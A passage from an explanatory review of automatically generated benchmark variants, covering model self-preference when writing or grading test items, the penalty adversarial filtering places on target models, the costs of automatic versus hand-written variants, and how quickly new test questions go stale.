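### Repetitive writing in less familiar languages

The team attributes much of the writing bias to a lack of variety. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts were more similar to its own texts on other topics than to the other models' texts. Some were so repetitive that they were barely usable. Four-word sequences recurred at least ten times in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

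In one case, Gemini wrote an Aymara text about mobile phones that repeats a single word more than 50 times. When translating the text, Gemini replaced the repetition with a sensible phrase about "various other activities". The team suggests that a model handles flaws in its own texts better than other models do, but the evidence is thin. Judging by the published percentages, Gemini's translations removed the repetition from 12 of the 89 repetitive texts Gemini wrote, compared with 8 for GPT-4.1's translations and 5 for Claude's.

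The choice of language had a much clearer effect. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was between −0.15 and 0.14. In the other direction it was between −0.16 and −0.62. The models' English texts were all about equally varied, which fits the explanation. However, grading bias also nearly disappeared for translations out of English even when people had written the original texts, which repetitive writing by the models can't explain. Perhaps a model recognises its own style more easily in English than in Bemba.

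The results were similar when the models wrote and graded open-ended questions for a chatbot. Gemini's and Claude's self-bias stayed within 0.07 of zero with English and Korean questions, but with Bemba questions it was −0.385 for Gemini and −0.180 for Claude. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with a self-bias of about −0.2 in all three languages. Most of the benchmarks that evaluators rewrite are in English, so the translation results probably overstate the self-bias in those benchmarks, although GPT-4.1's results show that it can still occur in English.

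One remedy is to generate more texts than needed and keep the most varied. Xu and colleagues kept the 50 of 200 texts that least resembled the author's other texts, and compared them with a random 50.

| Model | Writes only, random texts | Writes only, varied texts | Writes and grades, random texts | Writes and grades, varied texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.207 | −0.170 | −0.342 | −0.250 |
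| GPT-4.1 | −0.240 | −0.195 | −0.256 | −0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.053 | 0.045 | −0.616 | −0.600 |

Variety reduced the writing bias a little. It did almost nothing for GPT-4.1 and Claude when they also graded the answers.

### Wrong answers that the author repeats

A question with one right answer needs no grader, but it does need an answer key, and a model that writes the key can favour itself through its mistakes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied this with seven models that wrote questions in mathematics and other subjects. They defined self-bias differently, by dividing a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models:

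self-bias = (score ÷ average score) on the model's own test − (score ÷ average score) on a human-written test

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the average is 60%, and 50% on the human-written test, where the average is also 50%. Its scores are 1.10 and 1.00 times the averages, so its self-bias is 0.10. In this version, a positive number means that the model favours itself. The seven models averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 6 and 3.5 percentage points on a test with an average score of 60%.

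Contamination can distort this measure. If a model has trained on the human-written test, its ratio on that test is too high, and any new test will seem biased against it. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in some of their models.

They then ran three experiments to find the source of the advantage. To test the effect of style, they had each model paraphrase the human-written questions. To test subject matter, they had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer the questions a model had generated. To test wrong answers, they kept the human-written questions but used the model's own answers as the answer key.

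Wrong answers had the largest effect, accounting for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Subject matter contributed 18% and 11%, and style 15% and 9%. The three effects add up to more than the measured self-bias, so they must overlap, and the percentages are approximate.

An answer key written by a model can favour that model. Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of questions correctly, and A writes the key. The key is then wrong for 10 questions in every 100. If A makes the same mistakes when it takes the test, it scores 100%. B gets 81 of the 90 questions where the key is correct, and it gets marks on the other 10 only where it makes the same mistakes as A. If it shares none of them, it scores 81%, 19 points below an equally accurate model. In practice the gap would be smaller, because A won't repeat every mistake and B will share some of them.

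Much of the apparent favouritism therefore comes from faulty answer keys. Taking answers from a template's formula or a tested reference solution should remove most of it. Human checks may explain why Gill and colleagues found no self-bias in GPT-4 Turbo's DROP questions.

### Sharing the writing among several models

Yuan and colleagues tried four corrections. They had the models pool their lists of topics, paraphrase one another's questions, and revise their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. They also combined questions written by several models into one test, giving more weight to a model's questions if scores on them agreed with scores on the combined test.

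The table shows the results for mathematics. The last column is the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on a human-written one.

| Corrections | Self-bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Pooled topics | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| Paraphrasing by other models | 0.107 | 0.795 |
| Revised answer keys | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| All three, equal mix of authors | 0.022 | 0.922 |
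| All three, weighted mix of authors | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing authors. Revising the answer keys had a surprisingly small effect, given that wrong answers were the main cause of the bias, probably because most of the wrong answers remained. Judged by o3-mini, the share of correct answers in the keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full procedure cut self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and used about 30% more tokens.

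Mixing questions from several models works because each model has an advantage only on the questions it wrote, and its rivals have the same advantage on theirs. If writing a question raises a model's score on it by 10%, each of seven authors gains about 1.4% on the whole test, while a model that wrote no questions gains nothing. With three authors, that model's disadvantage is about 3.3%. The averages in the table don't show this disadvantage because they cover only models that helped to write the test.

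A larger test had mixed results. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) had many models from several developers write tasks for AI agents that use software tools, and tested 24 models on 750 of them. A program, rather than a model, checked whether the agent had achieved the required effects. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own family (models from the same developer) than on the rest, but individual differences ranged from 19.0 points lower for MiniMax-M3 to 28.2 points higher for GPT-5.4 mini. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others.

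These differences combine self-bias with task difficulty. If the GLM family wrote easier tasks, every model would do better on them. Separating the two effects would require subtracting the rivals' gain on the same tasks. For example, if rivals solved 60% of the GLM tasks and 40% of the others, easier tasks would account for 20 of GLM-5.1's 25.5 points.

Kamiński and colleagues also recalculated the leaderboard, leaving out each model's own-family tasks. GLM-5.1 dropped from second place to third, and only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in total. This suggests that own-family tasks had little effect on the ranking as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about GLM-5.1, because the recalculation compared models on slightly different sets of tasks.

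Other studies have found little favouritism between model families. Zheng and colleagues found that family effects in BenchBench were usually modest, though there were exceptions for particular subjects and families. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tested whether models can spot anomalies in text, and none of four families came first on the test it had generated. GPT models scored 0.53 points below the other models on the GPT-written test. However, this comparison doesn't adjust for ability, so it could miss favouritism. For example, a family that usually trails by five points but trails by only half a point on its own test would have gained 4.5 points.

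*AutoCodeBench* (2025) has a more informative design because it tracks the same models' scores through each stage of building a test. DeepSeek models wrote and checked the coding problems, and the team followed 3,600 of them. Removing easy problems hurt the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B more than it hurt the DeepSeek models. The checking stage, run by DeepSeek-R1, raised DeepSeek-R1's own score, but it helped OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3. The team concludes that the process probably favours DeepSeek slightly. The effect also seems to depend on a model's size and on whether it reasons before answering, so comparing models only by developer could miss some of the bias.

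### What happens to the target model

Automatic variants put the model they are designed to fool at a disadvantage, whereas they favour a model that helped write them. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this disadvantage in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and four tests of language understanding and common sense.

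The team used AFLite, a program that removes questions that are easy for a target model. After a little training on the task, the target converts each question into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers, each on a different random part of the training data, to predict the answers from those numbers. It drops the questions that enough classifiers get right and repeats this until it finds few more to drop. The team did this with each of the 18 models as the target and tested all 18 on every filtered set.

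Filtering against a stronger model generally made the test harder for all the models. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering against a large DeBERTa model, the strongest of the 18, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives 33%. Evidently, many of the examples that are hard for one model are also hard for others.

Filtering still hurt the target model more than the others. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the target, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. The team had trained the tested copy of each model separately from the copy used for filtering, so the penalty isn't limited to one copy's random errors and extends to other models built on the same base.

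Filtering also changed the ranking of models that weren't the target. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few questions can decide several places. Human annotators had also disagreed most on the questions that survived, so these places in the ranking depended on the most debatable answers in the key.

Hand-written questions can also penalise the model they were written to fool. For Adversarial NLI, people wrote questions to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. Phang and colleagues trained their models on older data and tested them on these questions. In the last two rounds, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly lower. A model that scores well below chance must be drawn to wrong answers rather than just not knowing the right ones, and the writers had been looking for questions that did this to RoBERTa-Large.

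Results were broadly similar for AdversarialQA, a reading test whose questions people wrote to make three target models fail. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on filtering, because only two of those targets were among the 18 models. But a person who keeps rewriting a question until a model fails is applying much the same filter as AFLite, so writing by hand avoids the penalty only if the writers don't choose questions based on whether a model fails them.

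In a one-page abstract, Phang and colleagues (2022) added a third method, TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms. They report that all three methods can make tests harder and rankings unstable, but give no separate figures for TextFooler. The original TextFooler experiments also suggest that rankings can be unstable, since most of the reviews that fooled BERT didn't fool other types of model.

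### Does a panel of targets remove the penalty?

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering against several different models at once. Whether this helps depends on how many failures the models share.

Suppose that every model fails the same 10% of candidate questions, and that each model also fails a random tenth of the rest. All the models are equally good, and each would solve 81% of the candidates. We keep a question only if every target model fails it, then test the targets and a model that was not a target on the questions we kept.

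| Number of targets | Candidates kept | Each target's score | Outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 0% | 43% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 0% | 7% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 0% | 1% |

With three targets, almost every remaining question is hard for all models, and the outsider's unfair lead is nearly gone. But if no question is hard for every model, and each model fails a random fifth of the candidates, the outsider scores 80% however many targets we use. Selecting questions with the panel then affects its members equally but puts them all at a disadvantage to any outside model.

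Models share some failures but not all of them. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, filtering against one model lowered the other models' scores too, but it lowered that model's own score more.

*ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of models to rewrite existing benchmarks. GPT-4o identifies the skill that a seed item tests, writes five candidate variants and checks their answers. Three models, drawn from a pool of six, then attempt the candidates. Over the whole benchmark, the program uses all six models about equally often. It keeps the candidates on which the three models do worst on average and shows them to GPT-4o as examples for the next round. After three rounds, it selects the final variant.

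The team compared this with a version that drew only one model for feedback on each question. These are the scores on GSM8K, in per cent.

| Model | Originals | Variants, one feedback model | Variants, three feedback models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 | 22.1 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.1 | 41.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 78.3 | 43.7 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
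| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 90.1 | 63.7 | 58.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 46.2 | 39.4 |

Feedback from three models made the variants harder for all six models. Three people checked 100 of the new questions and judged 96 correct, so faulty questions can't account for most of the drop in scores.

But the experiment doesn't show that a panel is fairer, because every model tested was also in the pool, with no outside model for comparison. If the version with one feedback model also rotates through the pool, it isn't a test against a single fixed target either.

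The published fairness score doesn't help answer this question. Liu and colleagues calculate it from how far each model's number of failures is from the average, and they calculate "separability" the same way from accuracy. A model's failures are the questions it didn't get right, so the two scores always add up to 100. A test that every model fails completely would get a perfect fairness score, and a test that correctly shows one model to be much better would get a lower one. On GSM8K, the version with one feedback model scored higher for fairness, at 88.7 compared with 87.8.

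Mistral's result is a reason for caution, because it lost only 12.8 points with three feedback models while the others lost between 31.5 and 47.7, and it rose from fifth place to third. One possible explanation is that the pool contains three Llama models, two Qwen models and one Mistral model, so using each model equally often gives Llama's weaknesses three times as much influence as Mistral's. The Llama and Qwen models may also have memorised more of GSM8K and lost that advantage on the new questions. Neither explanation is certain, because Mistral's loss on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, was not unusual.

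A better experiment would use two of the families to select the variants, test the third on them, and repeat this until each family had been left out once. If the left-out family's score consistently dropped less than the others', the panel would only be spreading the penalty among its members. P2NPCBench already uses different models to write, fail and check variants, which makes such comparisons easier.

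### When is the bias large enough to change a ranking?

Bias in the variants reverses the ranking of two models when it favours the weaker one by more than the true gap between them. The same bias can therefore change the order of two closely matched models without affecting the order of two models that are further apart.

Xu and colleagues had the three models that wrote their tests evaluate weaker open-weight models on translation from Bemba. All three tests ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. Their average ranks were about 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4, and none of the ranked models had written a test, so small preferences couldn't change the order. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all translated Chinese into English almost perfectly by their own grading, yet each came first on its own test, GPT-4.1 by 0.001 on the six-point scale. A lead that small is no reason to choose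 a model, but leaderboards based on the three tests would still show different winners.

For questions with a fixed answer, Yuan and colleagues' figures give a rough guide to the size of the advantage. In mathematics, when the average score is 60%, a model that writes the questions alone and supplies its own answer key gains about 6 points, which is more than many of the gaps between leading models. Their full set of corrections reduces the gain to less than one point. The penalty for target models is harder to summarise because it depends on how strictly the filter selects, but in Phang and colleagues' experiments it often lowered them by several places out of 18.

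If the same model writes the questions and serves as the target, its advantage as author may offset some of its penalty as target, so a normal-looking score is not evidence that the test is fair.

Evaluators can check a close result by comparing the two models only on questions that neither model's family wrote, graded or was a target for. Both models then answer the same questions, which they would not if the evaluator left out a different set for each. If the order changes, the original result was unreliable, though a small set can also change the order by chance, as may have happened with the 44 generated sets for CondaQA. This check requires a record of which models wrote, graded and selected each question.

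## What does a usable variant cost?

A language model can write a test question for less than a cent, but a person may need several minutes to check whether it is any good. Checking therefore makes up most of the cost of a usable automatic variant, while writing is usually the main cost of a manual one. Automatic variants are normally cheaper, but they may not be if few candidates pass the check and each one needs an expert to review it.

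### Writing, checking and throwing away

The cost of each variant that ends up in a test is

cost per usable variant = *F*/*K* + (*w* + *c*)/*a*

Here *F* is the fixed cost of designing the procedure and *K* is the number of variants the evaluator keeps. Each candidate costs *w* to write and *c* to check, and *a* is the acceptance rate. Dividing by *a* includes the cost of rejected candidates in the cost of each accepted one. At an acceptance rate of 15%, an evaluator pays for nearly seven candidates, on average, to get one variant.

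The figures below are made up for illustration and leave out the fixed cost.

| Variant | Writing | Checking | Acceptance rate | Cost per usable variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | $0.05 | $4 | 15% | $27.00 |
| Automatic | $0.05 | $4 | 90% | $4.50 |
| Hand-written | $40 | $4 | 90% | $48.89 |

Both acceptance rates are realistic, since BenchBench's filters accepted 89% of questions and AdvGLUE's accepted fewer than 15%.

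Checking makes up 99% of the cost of the automatic variants. Halving the cost of checking would lower the price in the first row from $27.00 to $13.67, while a free generator would lower it only to $26.67.

The automatic variants are cheaper in both rows, but only because a check costs $4. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates that an expert would charge about $50 to solve five problems from MATH, or $10 each. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, is harder. Skilled non-experts spent over half an hour on each question, even with access to the web. If a check takes half an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour, a hand-written variant costs $100 and an automatic one with a 15% acceptance rate costs $334. The generator would then need an acceptance rate of just over 50% to be cheaper, compared with about 8% when a check costs $4.

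A cheap automatic filter can lower the cost by reducing how many candidates people check. Suppose 15 of 100 candidates are sound, and a program costing 5 cents per candidate discards four-fifths of the faulty ones and none of the sound ones. People then check 32 candidates instead of 100, and the cost per usable variant drops from $27 to $9.20. If the program also discards a third of the sound candidates, the cost is $11.80.

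### What people's questions have cost

The best-known cost figures are for new questions, not variants. GPQA reportedly cost over $120,000 for 448 questions, or about $268 each. According to *Cost-of-Pass*, experts earned about $100 an hour for writing and checking the questions, so $268 would buy a little under three hours of their time, which seems reasonable for questions this hard. A variant should cost less, because its author starts from a question that already works.

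Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI. That is $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, and slightly less if we count the private ones. The prize pool understates the full cost, though. Contributors made more than 70,000 logged attempts, so the prizes come to about $7 an attempt, and the experts effectively donated much of their time. The prize pool also excludes the cost of reviewing. Phan and colleagues describe a first round of feedback from several graduate-level reviewers, a second round in which organisers and expert reviewers approved questions, and a public review after release. If about a quarter of the questions are still faulty, as the later repairs suggest, the prize money per sound question rises to about $267.

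Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, recorded how long they took to write 100 reading questions meant to fool a strong model of the time. An annotator working alone took about 11 minutes per attempt, and 21 of 49 attempts succeeded, which works out to 25 minutes 37 seconds for each question that fooled the model. Each success would cost $6.40 in wages at $15 an hour, or about $43 at GPQA's rate for experts.

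Working together increased wage costs without producing questions noticeably faster. Pairs used 46 minutes 17 seconds of combined working time per success, and groups of three used 1 hour 13 minutes. The elapsed time per success was between 23 and 26 minutes whether people worked alone, in pairs or in groups of three. The groups of three had only five successes, though, which is too few for a reliable average.

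All these times underestimate how long it takes to make a finished test, because they count questions before anyone had verified them. Romero Diaz and colleagues also thought many of their successful questions were unnatural. By comparison, most of Gardner and colleagues' edits took one to three minutes. Those editors started from an existing question and didn't have to fool a model, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the adversarial requirement.

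### Prices without people

The advertised prices of automatic tests are thousands of times lower. *OKBench* (2025) describes a system that turns the previous day's news into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,350 of them for $2.48, and a model validated them for another $1.73. Together, that is less than a fifth of a cent per question. Paying a person $4 to check each question would have added $9,400.

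*FinInteract* (2026), a test built on ambiguous financial questions, gives enough detail to use the formula. Model calls cost 3.5 cents per candidate passage, and about 11.3% of passages yielded an acceptable item, so each accepted item cost 31 cents. About half of that went on passages the system rejected. The figure excludes human spot checks of 10–20% of the accepted items. If checking an item costs $4 and 15% of accepted items are checked, this adds 60 cents per accepted item, about twice the cost of the model calls.

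*EternalMath* (2026), a benchmark that makes problems from mathematical theorems, contrasts its low cost with the prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam. It argues that automation replaces expert authors with a limited number of model calls and leaves people only an auditing role. This argument is convincing where running code can settle the answer. Elsewhere, auditing a sample costs less than checking every question, but it only estimates how many questions are faulty and leaves any faulty ones outside the sample in the test.

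### The same job, done by people and by a model

*ROBUT* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides a rare direct comparison of cost and quality. It took questions about tables and changed the column headings, the table contents or the wording of the question. For example, an annotator might rename a "runner-up" column "second place", or split a football "Score" column into home and away scores. Fifteen graduate students were paid $10 to $12 an hour to create the test. The team then had GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's model for code, produce the same kinds of changes.

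Two evaluators rated 100 examples of each kind from each source on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Change | Rated 4 or higher, people | Rated 4 or higher, model | Cost per 100, people | Cost per 100, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in a heading | 95.5% | 90.0% | $60 | $1.50 |
| Abbreviated heading | 90.5% | 82.5% | $60 | $1.50 |
| Column split into several | 90.0% | 63.5% | $100 | $6.00 |
| Redundant column hidden | 91.5% | 69.0% | $60 | $6.00 |
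| Related column added | 92.0% | 70.0% | $30 | $8.50 |
| Question reworded, single words | 96.0% | 90.0% | $80 | $1.50 |
| Question reworded, whole sentence | 94.0% | 92.0% | $80 | $1.50 |

Zhao and colleagues consider the model's work comparable to people's for headings and questions, but not for table contents. "Comparable" is a little generous, because when evaluators chose the better of two examples, with ties allowed, they favoured people's work for every kind of change. Even for whole-sentence rewording, they rated the human version better or equally good 74% of the time, and the model's 50%.

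These prices don't include checking, which changes the comparison. If we accept variants rated 4 or higher, the model is cheaper for heading synonyms unless a check costs more than about $9.50. For added columns, people become cheaper once a check costs more than 60 cents, or three minutes of work at $12 an hour. The model's mistakes could easily take that long to spot. It changed "the 1900's" to "the nineteenth century", and turned a question about a song with "Hey" in its name into one about a song called "Hey Ya!".

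The comparison also leaves out that the annotators were paid to reword questions in ways that changed a model's answers, which they could see as they worked. The generator had no such feedback, and the evaluators rated quality, not difficulty. Zhao and colleagues used the generated examples for training and kept the human-written ones for the test.

### Model drafts, human labels

People can also leave the drafting to a model and decide the answers themselves. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) did this for sentence pairs in the style of MNLI, labeled as implication, contradiction or neither. They picked MNLI examples that were ambiguous for a RoBERTa model during training and had GPT-3 write new pairs with the same pattern of reasoning. For instance, a pair about the chance that a part is free of defects led to one about vacant and occupied seats. The new pairs are closer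 to new questions than to variants, since both the subject and the answer could change.

Programs removed duplicates and malformed text, then kept the half that was most ambiguous for RoBERTa. Two crowd workers reviewed each of 118,724 pairs, at 12 cents per review. They could label, revise or discard a pair. The team kept 107,885 pairs, or 91%.

GPT-3's drafts cost $677.89 in total, and the reviews come to about $28,500. That is 27 cents per finished pair, nearly 98% of it for review. The illustrative figures at the start of this section had roughly the same proportions, although the drafts here came from a 2020 model at 2021 prices.

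The acceptance rate was high partly because the reviewers labelled the pairs themselves. The team had chosen equal numbers of seed pairs for each label, but only 15% of the finished pairs were contradictions, so GPT-3 often failed to reproduce the relationship in the seed pairs. Many labels would have been wrong if the team had reused those of the seeds, but a reviewer who labels such a pair afresh can still keep it. Reviewers rarely needed to rewrite a pair, and only 3.5% of the finished pairs were revisions. Liu and colleagues accepted a revision only if both reviewers had made one, because workers with more freedom tended to reintroduce the wording clues that are common in hand-written pairs.

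The price is too low for a test that needs reliable answers. At the workers' median pay of $22.72 an hour, 12 cents buys 19 seconds of work. When two reviewers chose different labels, the team picked one at random, which is tolerable for training data but not for a test. The published agreement score implies that reviewers agreed on roughly three-quarters of the pairs. Keeping only those would raise the price to about 36 cents. Paying for a third opinion might not settle the rest, because two members of the team relabelled 80 disputed pairs and agreed with each other on only 49% of them.

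### Does a $15 test rank models correctly?

A cheap test may be good enough if the evaluator only wants to know which model is better. *YourBench* (2025) describes a system that writes questions from documents. The system rebuilt seven MMLU subject tests from a few Wikipedia pages each, for under $15 in model calls. Ranking eight models by average score gave the same order on the new questions as on the originals.

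That result is less certain than it sounds. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 72B, and models that different are easy to rank. But averaging the published subject scores puts two pairs of models less than half a point apart on the new questions, and the sampling error on each average is about one point. Another set of questions could easily have reversed the order within either pair.

The correlation was only 0.30 across all 56 combinations of model and subject, mostly because the difficulty of the subjects changed. The new social science questions lowered every model's score by 24 to 42 points, while the new virology questions raised most scores. Within social science, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was still 0.88. The new tests are therefore reasonable for judging which model is better, but poor for comparing how much a model knows about virology and social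 science.

The $15 doesn't cover human checking either. Twenty annotators assessed 2,000 questions that the system had generated from other documents, with three ratings for each question, and judged about 85% valid. At 50 cents a rating, these ratings would cost $3,000. Their purpose was to validate the method, so an evaluator wouldn't need to repeat them for every test.

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) reports similar results for a separate system. An average run with GPT-4.1 cost about $16, half for writing the questions and half for answering them. The rank correlation with human-written questions was 0.91.

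### Costs before the first question

Published prices usually leave out the fixed cost, *F*. If designing a procedure costs $10,000, it adds $100 to the cost of each variant in a set of 100, but $1 in a set of 10,000. Automation therefore suits large sets best, and a skilled human editor may be cheaper for a set of 50.

Some of the fixed cost is computing, but most is probably people's time, which few studies report. Majurski and Matuszek used about twice as much computing power developing their system as they did in the final evaluations. Gill and colleagues tested their prompts on successive batches of generated items, and also paid people $1,744 for answers in their comparison of CondaQA and DROP. The 27 cents leaves out WANLI's qualification test, which 69 of 300 workers passed, and the time the researchers spent throughout the project reviewing annotations and emailing workers individual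 feedback.

### Running the test

Evaluating models on the finished variants costs the number of models times the number of questions, times the attempts per question, times the price of an attempt. Comparing variants with their seed items roughly doubles this cost, because every model has to answer both. A filter that keeps only the questions a target model fails adds the cost of that model's attempts at every candidate.

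Running models on a variant often costs very little for short questions, but for tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps it can cost more than writing the variant. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt, on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks. At that average, having nine models try one task eight times each costs about $132. A hand-written variant costs less, at $49, or $100 with an expert check. Saving money on checks makes little sense for such tasks, because a faulty task costs just as much to run as a sound one.

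Faulty questions also raise the cost by narrowing the gap between models' scores. The number of questions needed to detect a gap rises with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a gap of 8 points instead of 10 takes about one and a half times as many.

Evaluators can sometimes use far fewer questions. Hugging Face describes work that cut the computation for HELM, a large collection of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. Another project reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. If 100 questions are enough, an evaluator could have people write all of them for about $5,000 at the illustrative price, and a generator's ability to write thousands more would matter less. But choosing the most informative questions requires earlier models' results on all of them, and new variants don't have these results. Agent tests are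 also harder to shorten, with reductions of only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

The price of an attempt depends heavily on the model. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that do construction accounting, estimates that running its 40 tasks five times each costs between $0.78 and $2.98 on open-weight models. The same amount of text would cost about $12 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $57 on Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators who test only cheap models to save money will learn little about the strongest ones.

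Generating variants with a model of fixed ability keeps getting cheaper, but generation was already the smallest part of the total cost, and testing the latest models keeps getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) analysed prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models are larger and write much more reasoning, which outweighs the lower price per word.

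The cost of running a benchmark now varies widely. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of $26,000 for running GPT-6 Astra on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Its own test of about 100 everyday tasks is designed to cost less than $50 per complete run, so it can be repeated every day. Daily runs still cost as much as $18,000 a year, enough to pay for several hundred hand-written variants.

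## Can new variants keep pace with model training?

A generator can produce new variants in days, much faster than developers train new models, so automatic variants can be newer than the training data. It is harder to keep the variants difficult. In one test generated automatically from facts that change over time, some older and some newer than the models, GPT-4o answered about 95% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. People have written new questions that stayed hard for models trained on the old ones, but they needed more attempts per question as the models improved.

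### Two races

Variants have to be newer than a model's training data, or the model may have learned the answers. They also have to be hard enough for current models to get different scores. A set can meet one requirement without meeting the other. P2NPCBench's rewritten problems were new in 2026, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of those in the class P. An old and very hard set may still give models different scores, but partly because some have memorised more of it than others.

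How soon a released model could have trained on a new public test depends on the gap between the model's training cutoff and its release. GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023, and OpenAI released the model nine months later, in July 2024. With a gap that long, the first model that could have trained on a new test would come out nine months after the test.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues date the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to July 2026. A nine-month gap between training cutoff and release would put its cutoff around October 2025. Its training data could then include a test published in April 2025, but not the Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026 that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used for their new questions. The first model trained on that text would appear around June 2027, or January 2027 if the gap shrinks to four months. These dates are estimates, because the gap varies between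 models and fine-tuning can add more recent material.

Whether new variants can keep pace also depends on how fast models improve, and models change quickly. According to the Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026), Google added eight models to Android Bench, its programming leaderboard, and archived six on 8 July 2026. The archived models included Claude Opus 4.6, which researchers had been using as a leading model that spring.

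The longer a test takes to build, the less useful it becomes. If the questions are about recent events, those events are already entering training data while people write and check the questions. Invented questions can't leak during that time if they stay private until publication, but the models they were meant to challenge are getting better.

Suppose the gap is nine months, and models master any set within twelve months of the day work on it starts. The table counts months from that day. "Safe until" is the month when the first model that could have trained on the material comes out.

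| Questions | Ready | Safe until | Hard until | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events, automatic | 0.5 | 9 | 12 | 8.5 months |
| Recent events, hand-written | 6 | 9 | 12 | 3 months |
| Invented, automatic | 0.5 | 9.5 | 12 | 9 months |
| Invented, hand-written | 6 | 15 | 12 | 6 months |

Writing variants faster helps most when the questions are about recent events. Models master the invented, hand-written questions before any model could have trained on them, so leaks aren't what limits how long those questions stay useful.

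### The hand-written rounds

*Adversarial NLI* describes a method meant to keep a test from ever going out of date. After each round of questions, a stronger model was trained on the results, and crowd workers tried to fool that one. Repeating this would give the field a "moving" target. The published dataset has three rounds.

The new rounds stayed hard. BERT was the target only in the first round, so its scores on the later rounds are a reasonable guide to whether training on old questions helps with new ones. Scores are percentages, and guessing would give 33.

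| BERT's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Older datasets and round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1–2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1–3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

Training on the earlier rounds raised BERT's score on the next one by less than five points, and left it no better than guessing. Training on examples from the same round then added almost 13 points. This is partly because the writers of each new round tried to fool a model that had already trained on the earlier ones, and kept the questions it still got wrong.

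Each usable question also took more work in later rounds. On Wikipedia passages, the share of attempts that produced a verified error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 6.9% in the third, so writers needed about 14 attempts per usable question instead of about 5. The average time per verified error rose from 199 to 337 seconds. Against a model that fails on only 1% of attempts, writers would need about 100 attempts per usable question. The team raised the writers' pay as the rounds got harder, so the cost of each question probably rose faster than the time.

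Dynabench was an attempt to turn this procedure into a permanent service. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) announced a platform that would measure how easily people can fool a model. In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues describe how annotators tried to fool a target model in a web browser, much as crowd workers had for Adversarial NLI. According to *Dynatask* (2022), the platform began with four English tasks, each with one or more owners from the research community who collected the data and chose the metrics. *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a news item about the launch, reports that the platform's developers said they wouldn't know whether it would work until they tried.

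Dynabench later moved to MLCommons, an industry and research consortium that runs AI benchmarks. MLCommons counted more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 new examples, and promised an easier-to-use version. Facebook Research's *dynabench*, the original code repository, now only directs visitors to the new owner. It is unclear whether new rounds kept arriving whenever models caught up or, if they stopped, why.

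The rising number of attempts per question is one likely obstacle. Another is that somebody has to maintain each task, with little credit for a fifth or sixth round. Benchmarks are commonly neglected. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a 2022 count of 1,318 language benchmarks with at least one published result, only half of which had results from three or more dates.

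### Questions whose answers have changed

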